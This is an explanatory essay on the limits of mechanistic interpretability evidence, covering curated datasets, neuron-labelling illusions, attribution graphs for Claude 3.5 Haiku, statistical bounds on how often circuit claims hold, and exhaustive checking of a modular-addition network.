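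Li and Subramani see a similar risk for methods that edit a model's knowledge of a fact by changing particular weight matrices, since other behaviours may use the same matrices. They think their results apply less directly to methods that change a particular direction in a model's activations. Editing individual neurons might also disrupt other behaviours less, but the neurons that recur across a task's prompts may not control the answer, as happened with IOI. Anyone who edits a component based on a circuit should therefore test the edited model on new prompts from the original task, on other tasks and on ordinary text.

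## From curated datasets to natural text

McDougall and colleagues could describe head 10.7 more broadly because they tested it on web text. Most evidence about circuits comes from curated datasets, meaning inputs that researchers wrote or selected for an experiment. Anyone who uses a circuit account to explain what a model does in ordinary text therefore relies on an inference:

1. The account is true on the curated dataset.
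2. The curated dataset represents the behaviour as it occurs in ordinary text.
3. The account therefore describes what the model does in ordinary text.

Experiments support the first premise. The second often goes unstated, although the field's wider aims depend on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) presents mechanistic interpretability as a possible way to understand systems whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations nobody can yet predict.

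Random sampling would make the second premise true, apart from chance error. For example, researchers could search a large corpus for places where GPT-2 small has to choose between two people's names, test the three-step account on 1,000 of them chosen at random, and estimate how often the account fails on the rest.

Template datasets aren't samples of this kind, but they can still represent the behaviour if their differences from ordinary text don't affect the mechanism. For example, every original IOI prompt contains just two people. This difference is harmless if GPT-2 small predicts a name in the same way in a paragraph about five people, but testing that requires prompts with more than two people.

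### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Even natural text can mislead if it all comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied whether single neurons in BERT's last layer had recognizable meanings. BERT is a 2018 language model that researchers often used to turn sentences into vectors. The usual way to interpret a neuron was to find the sentences that activated it most and look for a common theme.

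The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date. In those from the novels, somebody took out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had used only one of these sources would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the source.

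To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's vector space, or random sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found a pattern | They disagreed |
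|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, in that the top sentences had something in common. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

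Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each source occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its vector. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each source. The second is that sentences with similar content lie close together. A neuron's top ten sentences often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, even if the neuron doesn't track that topic elsewhere. The third is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of sets, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

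Some neurons did have a more general meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose through five bands. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce. Five frequencies in random order would steadily rise or fall 1 time in 60, so if the sources were independent, this would happen in all four about 1 time in 13 million.

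All four sources were natural text. A researcher who replaces a template dataset with Wikipedia has still chosen one kind of text and would need to check that the result holds in others.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A circuit is a simplified version of a model, and the simplification can depend on the data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which bracket closes next in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The second attention layer did this by attending to the most recent bracket still open.

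Friedman and colleagues then compressed the vectors that determine where this layer attends. They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions in which the vectors varied most, and discarded the other directions. With only four dimensions left, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it.

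The compressed vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar strings, but the original model relied on finer distinctions for new ones. A circuit could fail on new inputs in the same way if the search discards an edge because it contributes little on the discovery distribution.

In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than 10 deep. Someone who studied it would instead have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar data may therefore not match it on another.

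Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Compressing one attention head at a time changed the predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. When one of the heads was compressed, the prediction stayed the same for 75% of these words in Java and for as few as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting than the training data, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help to predict brackets. The researchers tested small models and simplified only one component at a time, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to circuits in larger models.

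### Answer letters in Chinchilla

The same problem appeared in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark. They wanted to know how the model gets from the text of the right answer to the matching letter, A, B, C or D.

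They found a group of "correct letter heads", which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. The vectors that determine this attention could be compressed to three dimensions with no loss of performance on the benchmark. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels. They changed the prompts to find out:

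| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks between answers | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error) |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did poorly |

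The result for numbers gives little evidence for or against the account, since the model mostly lacked the behaviour the account was meant to explain. The result for random letters does count against it. The three dimensions seem to represent partly an item's place in the list and partly the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that lists labelled A to D may have been much more common in the training data.

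Benchmark questions about sociology or biology are far more varied than the IOI templates, but they all used the same four labels, so testing on them couldn't show that the heads depended on those labels. Lieberum and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the exact distribution they tested, although they saw the same results on artificial multiple-choice questions.

### Recent results on subject-verb agreement

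Newer studies of subject-verb agreement have given apparently conflicting results. In this task, the model chooses a verb form such as "is" or "are" to match the subject. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences from different templates. Circuits shared many edges within a template group but almost none across groups. Since the number of possible templates is practically unlimited, the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

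*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that generalizes to other templates and to naturalistic sentences. One test copied the circuit's activations between sentences whose subjects differed in number and measured how far the model's choice of verb changed. Copying between templates worked about as well as copying within one, except that activations from the simplest template worked less well in the others. The circuit also worked with subjects and verbs outside the original list of 16 nouns and six verb forms. For new verbs, copying activations moved the model's preference 85% of the way to its natural value.

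The two results may be compatible, because one study compares edges and the other tests whether whole components carry interchangeable information. A model could use the same components in every template but connect them differently. The low overlap between template groups is still more worrying than the low overlap between word-frequency bands in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, because the circuits here were consistent within each group, whereas in that study even repeated searches on the same band disagreed.

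The result on naturalistic sentences is encouraging for this task, but agreement may be an unusually favourable case because a grammatical rule applies the same way whatever the sentence is about. Naturalistic sentences also aren't necessarily a random sample of what people write, so the result doesn't establish how often the circuit fails in ordinary text.

### Base rates

Some claims can fail in ordinary text even if a component behaves there exactly as it did in the experiment. Suppose researchers label a sparse autoencoder feature "legal citations". The feature fires (has an activation above zero) on 95% of tokens in legal citations and on 1% of all other tokens. In ordinary text, 1 token in 10,000 is in a legal citation.

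| | Balanced curated set | One million tokens of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other tokens | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Firings on target cases | 950 | 95 |
| Firings on other tokens | 10 | 9,999 |
| Share of firings that are target cases | 99.0% | 0.94% |

The label looks nearly perfect on the curated set, but in ordinary text more than 99% of the feature's firings are unrelated to legal citations. The feature responds to each kind of token at the same rate in both datasets, so the difference comes only from the mix of tokens.

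The general formula for the share of firings that are target cases is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1 - c)(1 - b)}$$

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of tokens that are target cases. The sensitivity, s, is the proportion of target cases on which the feature fires, and the specificity, c, is the proportion of other tokens on which it does not fire. In the example, b = 0.0001, s = 0.95 and c = 0.99.

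A specificity of 99% is far too low for such a rare target. For even half of the firings to be legal citations, the feature would have to fire on no more than about 1 in 10,500 other tokens. A curated set with 1,000 other tokens can't establish this. Even if the feature fired on none of them, its true rate of false firings could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, only about 3% of its firings in ordinary text would be legal citations.

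Curated data is the practical way to measure sensitivity to a rare target, as long as the collected cases are varied enough. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain only about one legal citation, so researchers who want to know how many citations the feature misses need to collect them deliberately. Measuring specificity, by contrast, requires a large amount of ordinary text.

The feature fires on legal citations in both columns of the table, but in ordinary text it also fires on other text, so there its firing doesn't mean that the model is reading a legal citation. Someone who monitors a model by watching for a feature needs to be able to infer what the model is reading from the feature's activity, and so does someone who finds the feature active in a circuit and uses its label to explain what the model is doing.

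### Why top examples aren't enough

Researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. In the example, suppose the feature's activation is 10 when it fires on a citation and 2 when it fires on anything else. The 95 strongest firings in a million tokens are then all citations, so a researcher who looks at the top 50 will see only citations. But the weak firings are so numerous that they account for about 95% of the feature's total activation.

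Whether the weak firings matter depends on how later components use them. If those components are unaffected by activations below 5, the label is accurate for practical purposes. If they respond in proportion to the activation, most of what the feature contributes is unrelated to citations. Top examples can't distinguish these cases. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) raises the same objection to studies that have people rate labels using only top examples, and adds that such studies don't check whether every input that fits the label makes the neuron fire.

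In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how well 18 common scoring methods detect bad labels. Suppose a neuron fires only on cats and dogs, and a researcher labels it "animals". The label is too broad, but a score based only on the inputs that make the neuron fire would be perfect, because all of those inputs are animals.

To test for this error, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct label for a neuron and added it to random other inputs until twice as many inputs had it. A useful score should then fall. They also did the reverse, removing the label from half the inputs it belonged to. Only five of the 18 methods reliably passed both tests.

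Most methods could detect the extra labels when the concept appeared in more than a tenth of inputs. For rarer concepts, adding the labels hardly changed accuracy and several other scores, because nearly all inputs neither fit the label nor made the neuron fire. On a random sample of inputs, the correlation between label and activation passed the test, falling for 99.9% of neurons. When half the sample consisted of the inputs that activated the neuron most, as in some earlier studies, it fell for only 60%. So even a score that passes this test can become unreliable when researchers select inputs by how strongly the neuron responds.

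### Features that miss similar cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the opposite error, where a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Their main test covered 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B.

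Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 easiest to interpret, 82 fired on at most half of the new, similar passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. People who compared a sample of the passages that failed to activate a feature with the original passages rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", close to the 83% for genuine examples, so poor imitation doesn't fully explain the failures.

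One known cause is that a narrow feature can replace a broader one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead. A circuit that contains the mathematics feature might then explain how the model handles geometry but not algebra, which a reader would not expect from the feature's label. Larger dictionaries did worse on average, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

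These scores may overstate performance on ordinary text. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The new passages also imitated text on which the feature had already fired. If a feature for harmful requests fires only on questions about weapons, its examples and their imitations will all be about weapons. The feature could then get a perfect score while missing every request about fraud.

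### What controlled prompts are good for

Controlled prompts are still useful alongside natural text. In an ordinary paragraph, the correct name may be the one mentioned least often, but it may also be the paragraph's topic or part of a phrase that appeared earlier. A model that predicts the name correctly could be using any of these clues. Controlled prompts let researchers change one clue while keeping the others fixed. The DoubleIO prompts did this, and they separated the clues more cleanly than any amount of passive observation would have.

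Controlled experiments can't reveal the effect of something they never include. Friedman and colleagues compare interpretability with research on the retina, which long relied on simple bars and grids. When neuroscientists used more natural images, they found, among other things, that some neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Bars and grids alone could never have revealed this. Natural data is useful for discovering what to test, but confirming such a finding still takes a controlled experiment in which only the relative motion changes.

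Biologists have a similar problem when they extrapolate from animals to people. To justify the step from rats to humans, they need to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects. But if they already knew that much about humans, they wouldn't need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. He proposes working out the mechanism in rats and then comparing only the stages at which humans are likely to differ. If earlier differences can affect the outcome only through a later stage, comparing that stage may be enough.

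For IOI, the likely differences are that ordinary text contains more names, repetitions and pronouns than the templates. Researchers could collect passages with these properties and check whether the S-inhibition heads still steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This would take far fewer experiments than testing the whole circuit on every kind of sentence. But the shortcut is less reliable in a transformer than in Steel's ideal case, because the residual stream lets information bypass any particular head. Researchers would therefore also have to check that the answer still depends on the heads they examined.

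Nancy Cartwright's work on public policy concerns a different gap, between "it worked there" and "it will work here". One of her examples is a nutrition programme that educated mothers in Tamil Nadu, India. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little success, partly because husbands often did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled how the family shared its food. The programme needed mothers to be in charge of food, which Cartwright calls a support factor. The labels A to D may be a support factor for Chinchilla's correct letter heads. Every benchmark question had these labels, so the original data did not show that the heads needed them.

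Researchers can therefore justify extending a circuit claim from curated to ordinary text when they have good evidence that the same mechanism operates in ordinary text, that its support factors are usually present there, and that other influences rarely change the result. Unlike biologists and policymakers, they can experiment on the target directly. Designing the intervention is the hard part, because a passage from the web doesn't come with a matching corrupted version or a single right answer.

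### When curated evidence misleads

More prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct any of the following errors:

| What is wrong with the curated data | Resulting error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties always occur together | The account may name the wrong one | In the original IOI prompts, the repeated name is always the giver's |
| A support factor never varies | The account leaves out something the mechanism needs | The answer labels are always A to D |
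| Researchers chose inputs by the model's response | Weak responses and failures don't appear | Labels based on top examples |
| The target is far more common than in ordinary text | The component's activity seems to indicate the target more reliably than it does | The legal citation feature |
| Researchers fitted a simplification to the same data | The simplified model lacks information that matters elsewhere | Compressed attention in the bracket model |
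| Ordinary text offers other ways to reach the same answer | The mechanism seems responsible for more answers than it is | A name that continues a repeated phrase |

Curated data can also make an account too narrow, as happened when researchers named head 10.7 after its role on IOI prompts.

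## From one prompt's attribution graph to a class of behaviour

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, whereas every circuit discussed so far covers a set of prompts, however narrow. The graph shows which features and connections contributed to the model's output on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each graph explains a single output in such detail that it is easy to mistake for an account of how the model works in general.

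### Building the graph

One of the prompts they studied is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Tracing this answer takes seven steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLP blocks. This is a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the blocks' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Training penalizes activity, so on average only 235 of the 30 million features are active at each token.
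2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns. Also freeze the normalization factors, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer.
3. Add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's imitation.
4. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributes to each later feature and to the output.
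5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change the activity of some groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing attention and normalization makes the fourth step simple, because the direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

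$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from "Texas" (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from error nodes. Its total input is 4.0, half of it from "Texas".

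The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. In the pruned Dallas graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "say Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

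The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### What holds only for this prompt

With its error nodes and frozen values, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the Dallas prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Without these corrections, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of their test prompts, although they had left out the easiest ones.

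The corrections also make the graph specific to its prompt. If the question is about Oakland, the "Texas" features are inactive and their edges disappear. The attention patterns, normalization factors and errors also change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They call their graphs only "locally valid" and regard globally valid circuits as the field's goal.

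Even on its own prompt, a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the corrected model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew in later layers. Their interventions in the case studies were also coarse, since they usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

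### Prompts the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure:

| What the graph misses | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model attends where it does | "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" | The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the repeated "Aunt" that led the model there |
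| Activity that the transcoder can't reproduce | A request for malware with scrambled spelling | Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the source of the refusal is unknown |
| Features that are inactive because others suppressed them | "Can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress | The graph leaves them out unless a researcher adds them |
| Concepts that the transcoder splits into many features | Twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" | No feature is active on all twelve |

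*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns, which addresses the first problem.

The quarter of prompts where the method succeeds is unlikely to be representative of the rest. The original method fails when a behaviour depends crucially on attention, so the published graphs over-represent mechanisms that depend on MLP blocks. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are a biased sample and call them "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts.

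### Weights that hold across prompts

Part of each graph stays the same from prompt to prompt. The weight between two features is fixed if they are connected directly through the residual stream. One might hope to identify a general circuit from these weights without choosing any prompts.

The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair of them has some weight between its members, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

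To filter these out, they adjusted each weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

V is the fixed weight and 𝔼 is an average over a collection of text. Suppose two sources each connect to the same target with a weight of 2. If the first has an average activation of 3 when the target is active, and the second is never active when the target is, the adjusted weights are 6 and 0. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

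But the adjusted weights depend on the text used for the averages, so they no longer describe the network independently of its inputs. They also miss inhibition, because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together and the adjusted weight is zero. And they leave out connections that run through attention heads.

The fixed weights were easiest to read in a very narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did not need to sample prompts, because they could run Haiku on all 10,000 of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least ten of these prompts, and most of the connections between those features were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5.

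This survey didn't show where else the same features operate. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in astronomical tables and in journal citations, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume gives the year of publication. When they replaced it in one citation with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

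### One occasion and a type of occasion

The philosopher Stuart Glennan uses the term "ephemeral mechanism" for a mechanism whose parts come together only briefly, often by chance. For example, a car crash might result from a patch of ice, a worn tyre and a driver looking at a phone. Each step follows a general rule, such as that worn tyres slip more easily on ice, but the combination may never recur. An investigator can explain the crash correctly without claiming that crashes usually happen this way.

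An attribution graph supports a claim about a single prompt, such as "On this prompt, Haiku reached 'Austin' partly through Texas." The claim "Haiku answers questions about state capitals by first identifying the state" covers a whole class of questions, and any question in that class that Haiku answers in another way would be an exception to it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because researchers can rerun the same prompt exactly and intervene as often as they like. That helps them correctly identify what caused the output on that prompt, but even many experiments on the Dallas prompt reveal little about the Oakland prompt.

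Moving from the occasion to the type requires further work:

1. Define a class of prompts and draw from it at random. For state capitals, one could fix the wording and draw the city from a list of all US cities with more than 100,000 people.
2. Decide what counts as the same path in a different graph.
3. Count how many graphs contain the path, and how many are unreadable.
4. Intervene on new prompts from the class.

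Open-source software such as *circuit-tracer* can generate the graphs for any model that has trained transcoders, so producing many graphs is no longer a serious obstacle. Matching them is harder, because their features can differ from prompt to prompt. The Oakland graph contains no "Texas" features, so the path recurs only if we describe its features by role, as representing whichever state contains the city.

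Attribution graphs for prompts about the same concept can contain different features. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Requiring identical features would therefore make a path seem rarer than it is. Grouping features by hand after seeing each graph could make it seem more common than it is, because a researcher who expects a "state" step will probably find features to put in it. Researchers need to fix the grouping rule and the layers and strengths of the interventions before tracing the new graphs, so that they don't get several chances to confirm their account on each prompt.

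In one rhyming poem, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line ending in that word. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 new, randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the next line with the injected word 70% of the time. So the model can use a planned word in many poems, but the test doesn't show how often it plans one without the injection.

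### How many prompts are enough?

If the path is absent on a share p of the class, the chance that n randomly drawn prompts all show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 prompts, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14, so up to 14% of the class could be exceptions even though none appeared in the sample.

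| Random prompts, all showing the path | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 20 prompts lacks the path, the bound rises to about 22%. With one exception, it takes 93 prompts to bring the bound down to 5%.

These figures don't apply to prompts that a researcher picked by hand, because the calculation assumes that every prompt in the class was equally likely to be chosen. Suppose a model uses the path on 30% of prompts, and a researcher keeps trying prompts until 20 of them show it clearly. All 20 published graphs contain the path, but the exception rate is 70%. The bias can also be unintentional. Someone who thinks of 20 cities will mostly think of famous ones, and a model may be more likely to have memorized the answers for those. Adding more famous cities to the list wouldn't remove this bias.

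Discarding unreadable graphs causes a similar problem. Suppose researchers draw 80 prompts at random, can read only 20 of the graphs, and find the path in all 20. The 14% bound then covers only prompts with readable graphs, and the path might be absent from the other 60. Lindsey and colleagues had this difficulty when they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the rest or the transcoder lacked the right features.

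### Thousands of circuits for one task

A tracing method that needs less compute lets researchers compare circuits across a whole dataset. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from a single ordinary run of the model, without a replacement model or a second prompt for comparison.

ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the residual stream at both tokens. ACC++ splits both vectors into contributions from earlier components, then splits each contribution into the directions the head responds to. One component's contribution along one direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order until the weight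 falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. ACC++ therefore explains the attention patterns that the original attribution graphs took as given, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

The dataset contained 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For every prompt that a model answered correctly, ACC++ traced a separate circuit. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared:

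| Model | How the circuits cluster |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clear clusters, one for each name order, with no clear effect of wording |
| Pythia-160M | Many smaller clusters, which mostly follow the wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | No clean division by name order or wording |

A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small might have concluded that name order is what matters for IOI circuits, which is false for the other two models. The clusters also depend on the level of detail, and are clearer when the comparison includes the direction of each signal, not only the components.

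The paper explains the two clusters in GPT-2 small by comparing a representative circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. Both circuits contain name mover head 9.9, but it receives very different signals in each. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the name with that mark. On "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, "Justin", comes first, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

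This explanation is less secure than the clusters. The representatives are single prompts, and they differ in wording, names and objects as well as name order. The clustering suggests that wording matters little in GPT-2 small, but the "second item" signal could still be less common elsewhere in its cluster. Every prompt already has a circuit, so one could check this by counting how many circuits contain the signal. The descriptions of the signals also come from a language model, and the paper calls them "suggestive but not conclusive".

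A second dataset had 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In both mGPT and Gemma-2 2B, most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. mGPT's circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, while Gemma-2 2B's clustered only by language. Circuits tended to be more alike for more closely related languages, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

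### Averaging over graphs

Another way to combine graphs is to average them. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 harmful requests from a benchmark and ranked the features by their average influence on the output. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to each other in the adjusted weights. This is much better evidence about refusals in general than any single graph.

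An average influence, like an average faithfulness score, can hide differences between prompts. Averaging each feature separately also doesn't show whether the features form the same path on any particular prompt. Reporting how many of the 200 graphs contain a given path would address both problems. If the prompts were a random sample and all 200 graphs contained the path, the exception rate would be at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

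### Does Haiku "routinely" reason in steps?

Some general statements in the literature rest on only a few graphs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku is sceptical of users' requests by default, based on one prompt about a real athlete and one about an invented athlete. This has some further support, because the features that activate "can't answer" fire on a wide range of text in the chat format. Willison's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the three graphs about the opposite of "small" as "hinting at" generalization across languages, which is about as much as three prompts can support. Lindsey and colleagues add broader evidence by comparing translated paragraphs, but that experiment tests whether languages share features, not circuits.

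The experiments on the Dallas prompt make a good case that Haiku used a Texas step on that prompt, since replacing the Texas features with those of another state changed the capital it gave. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" makes a stronger claim in its introduction, that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps, and gives the Dallas prompt as its first example.

The swap with California also shows that the second step, from state to capital, works for at least one other state. In Woodward's terms, the relation is invariant under some changes to the state. But Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed much stronger interventions when they injected places that aren't US states, so the step may not work equally well for every kind of place.

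"Routinely" is a claim about frequency, which neither the graph nor the swap measures. The Dallas graph contains a shortcut alongside the Texas step, and for other cities the shortcut might contribute most to the answer. Even if Dallas had been chosen at random, one graph would be consistent with an exception rate of 95%. The other case studies, such as medical diagnoses, show intermediate steps in different settings, but they come from the same selected sample. Together they support the claim that Haiku can reason in steps on several kinds of task. It may well do so routinely, but showing that would require other evidence.

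The same question can also appear to be answered differently in another model. ACC++ traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, where a late attention head responds to geographic associations at "Dallas" and moves "Austin" from there to the end of the prompt. This could be a shortcut that skips Texas, or the MLP blocks could compute the Texas step first, which ACC++ wouldn't detect.

To test Haiku directly, researchers could draw 59 cities at random from the list, suppress the features for the right state in each case, and check whether the answer changes. Suppression is more informative here than swapping, because an injected state might change the answer even on a prompt where Haiku would otherwise have used the shortcut. If Haiku stopped giving the right capital in all 59 cases, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that it depends on the state features for at least 95% of the cities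 on the list, for questions worded this way. They would still have to check that suppressing unrelated features of similar strength leaves the answers unchanged.

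## Proving a circuit claim over a stated domain

Ruling out every exception to a circuit claim requires checking every input or proving the claim, because a sample of prompts can miss exceptions. Both methods require a domain with exact boundaries, so most of this work concerns small networks trained on artificial tasks.

### Checking every input

Modular addition has a domain small enough to check completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

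According to their account, the network treats numbers as angles. It represents each input by sines and cosines at five frequencies, then combines them into sines and cosines of the sum. The logit of each candidate answer c is then approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here a and b are the inputs, k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each α is a fitted weight. All five cosines peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

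The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those logits with the formula's, the error on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula is slightly better at addition than the network. The claim that the formula gives the right answer is therefore different from the claim that it gives the network's logits. Checking every input pair can settle both claims, but only the first could be exactly true, because the formula doesn't fully match the logits.

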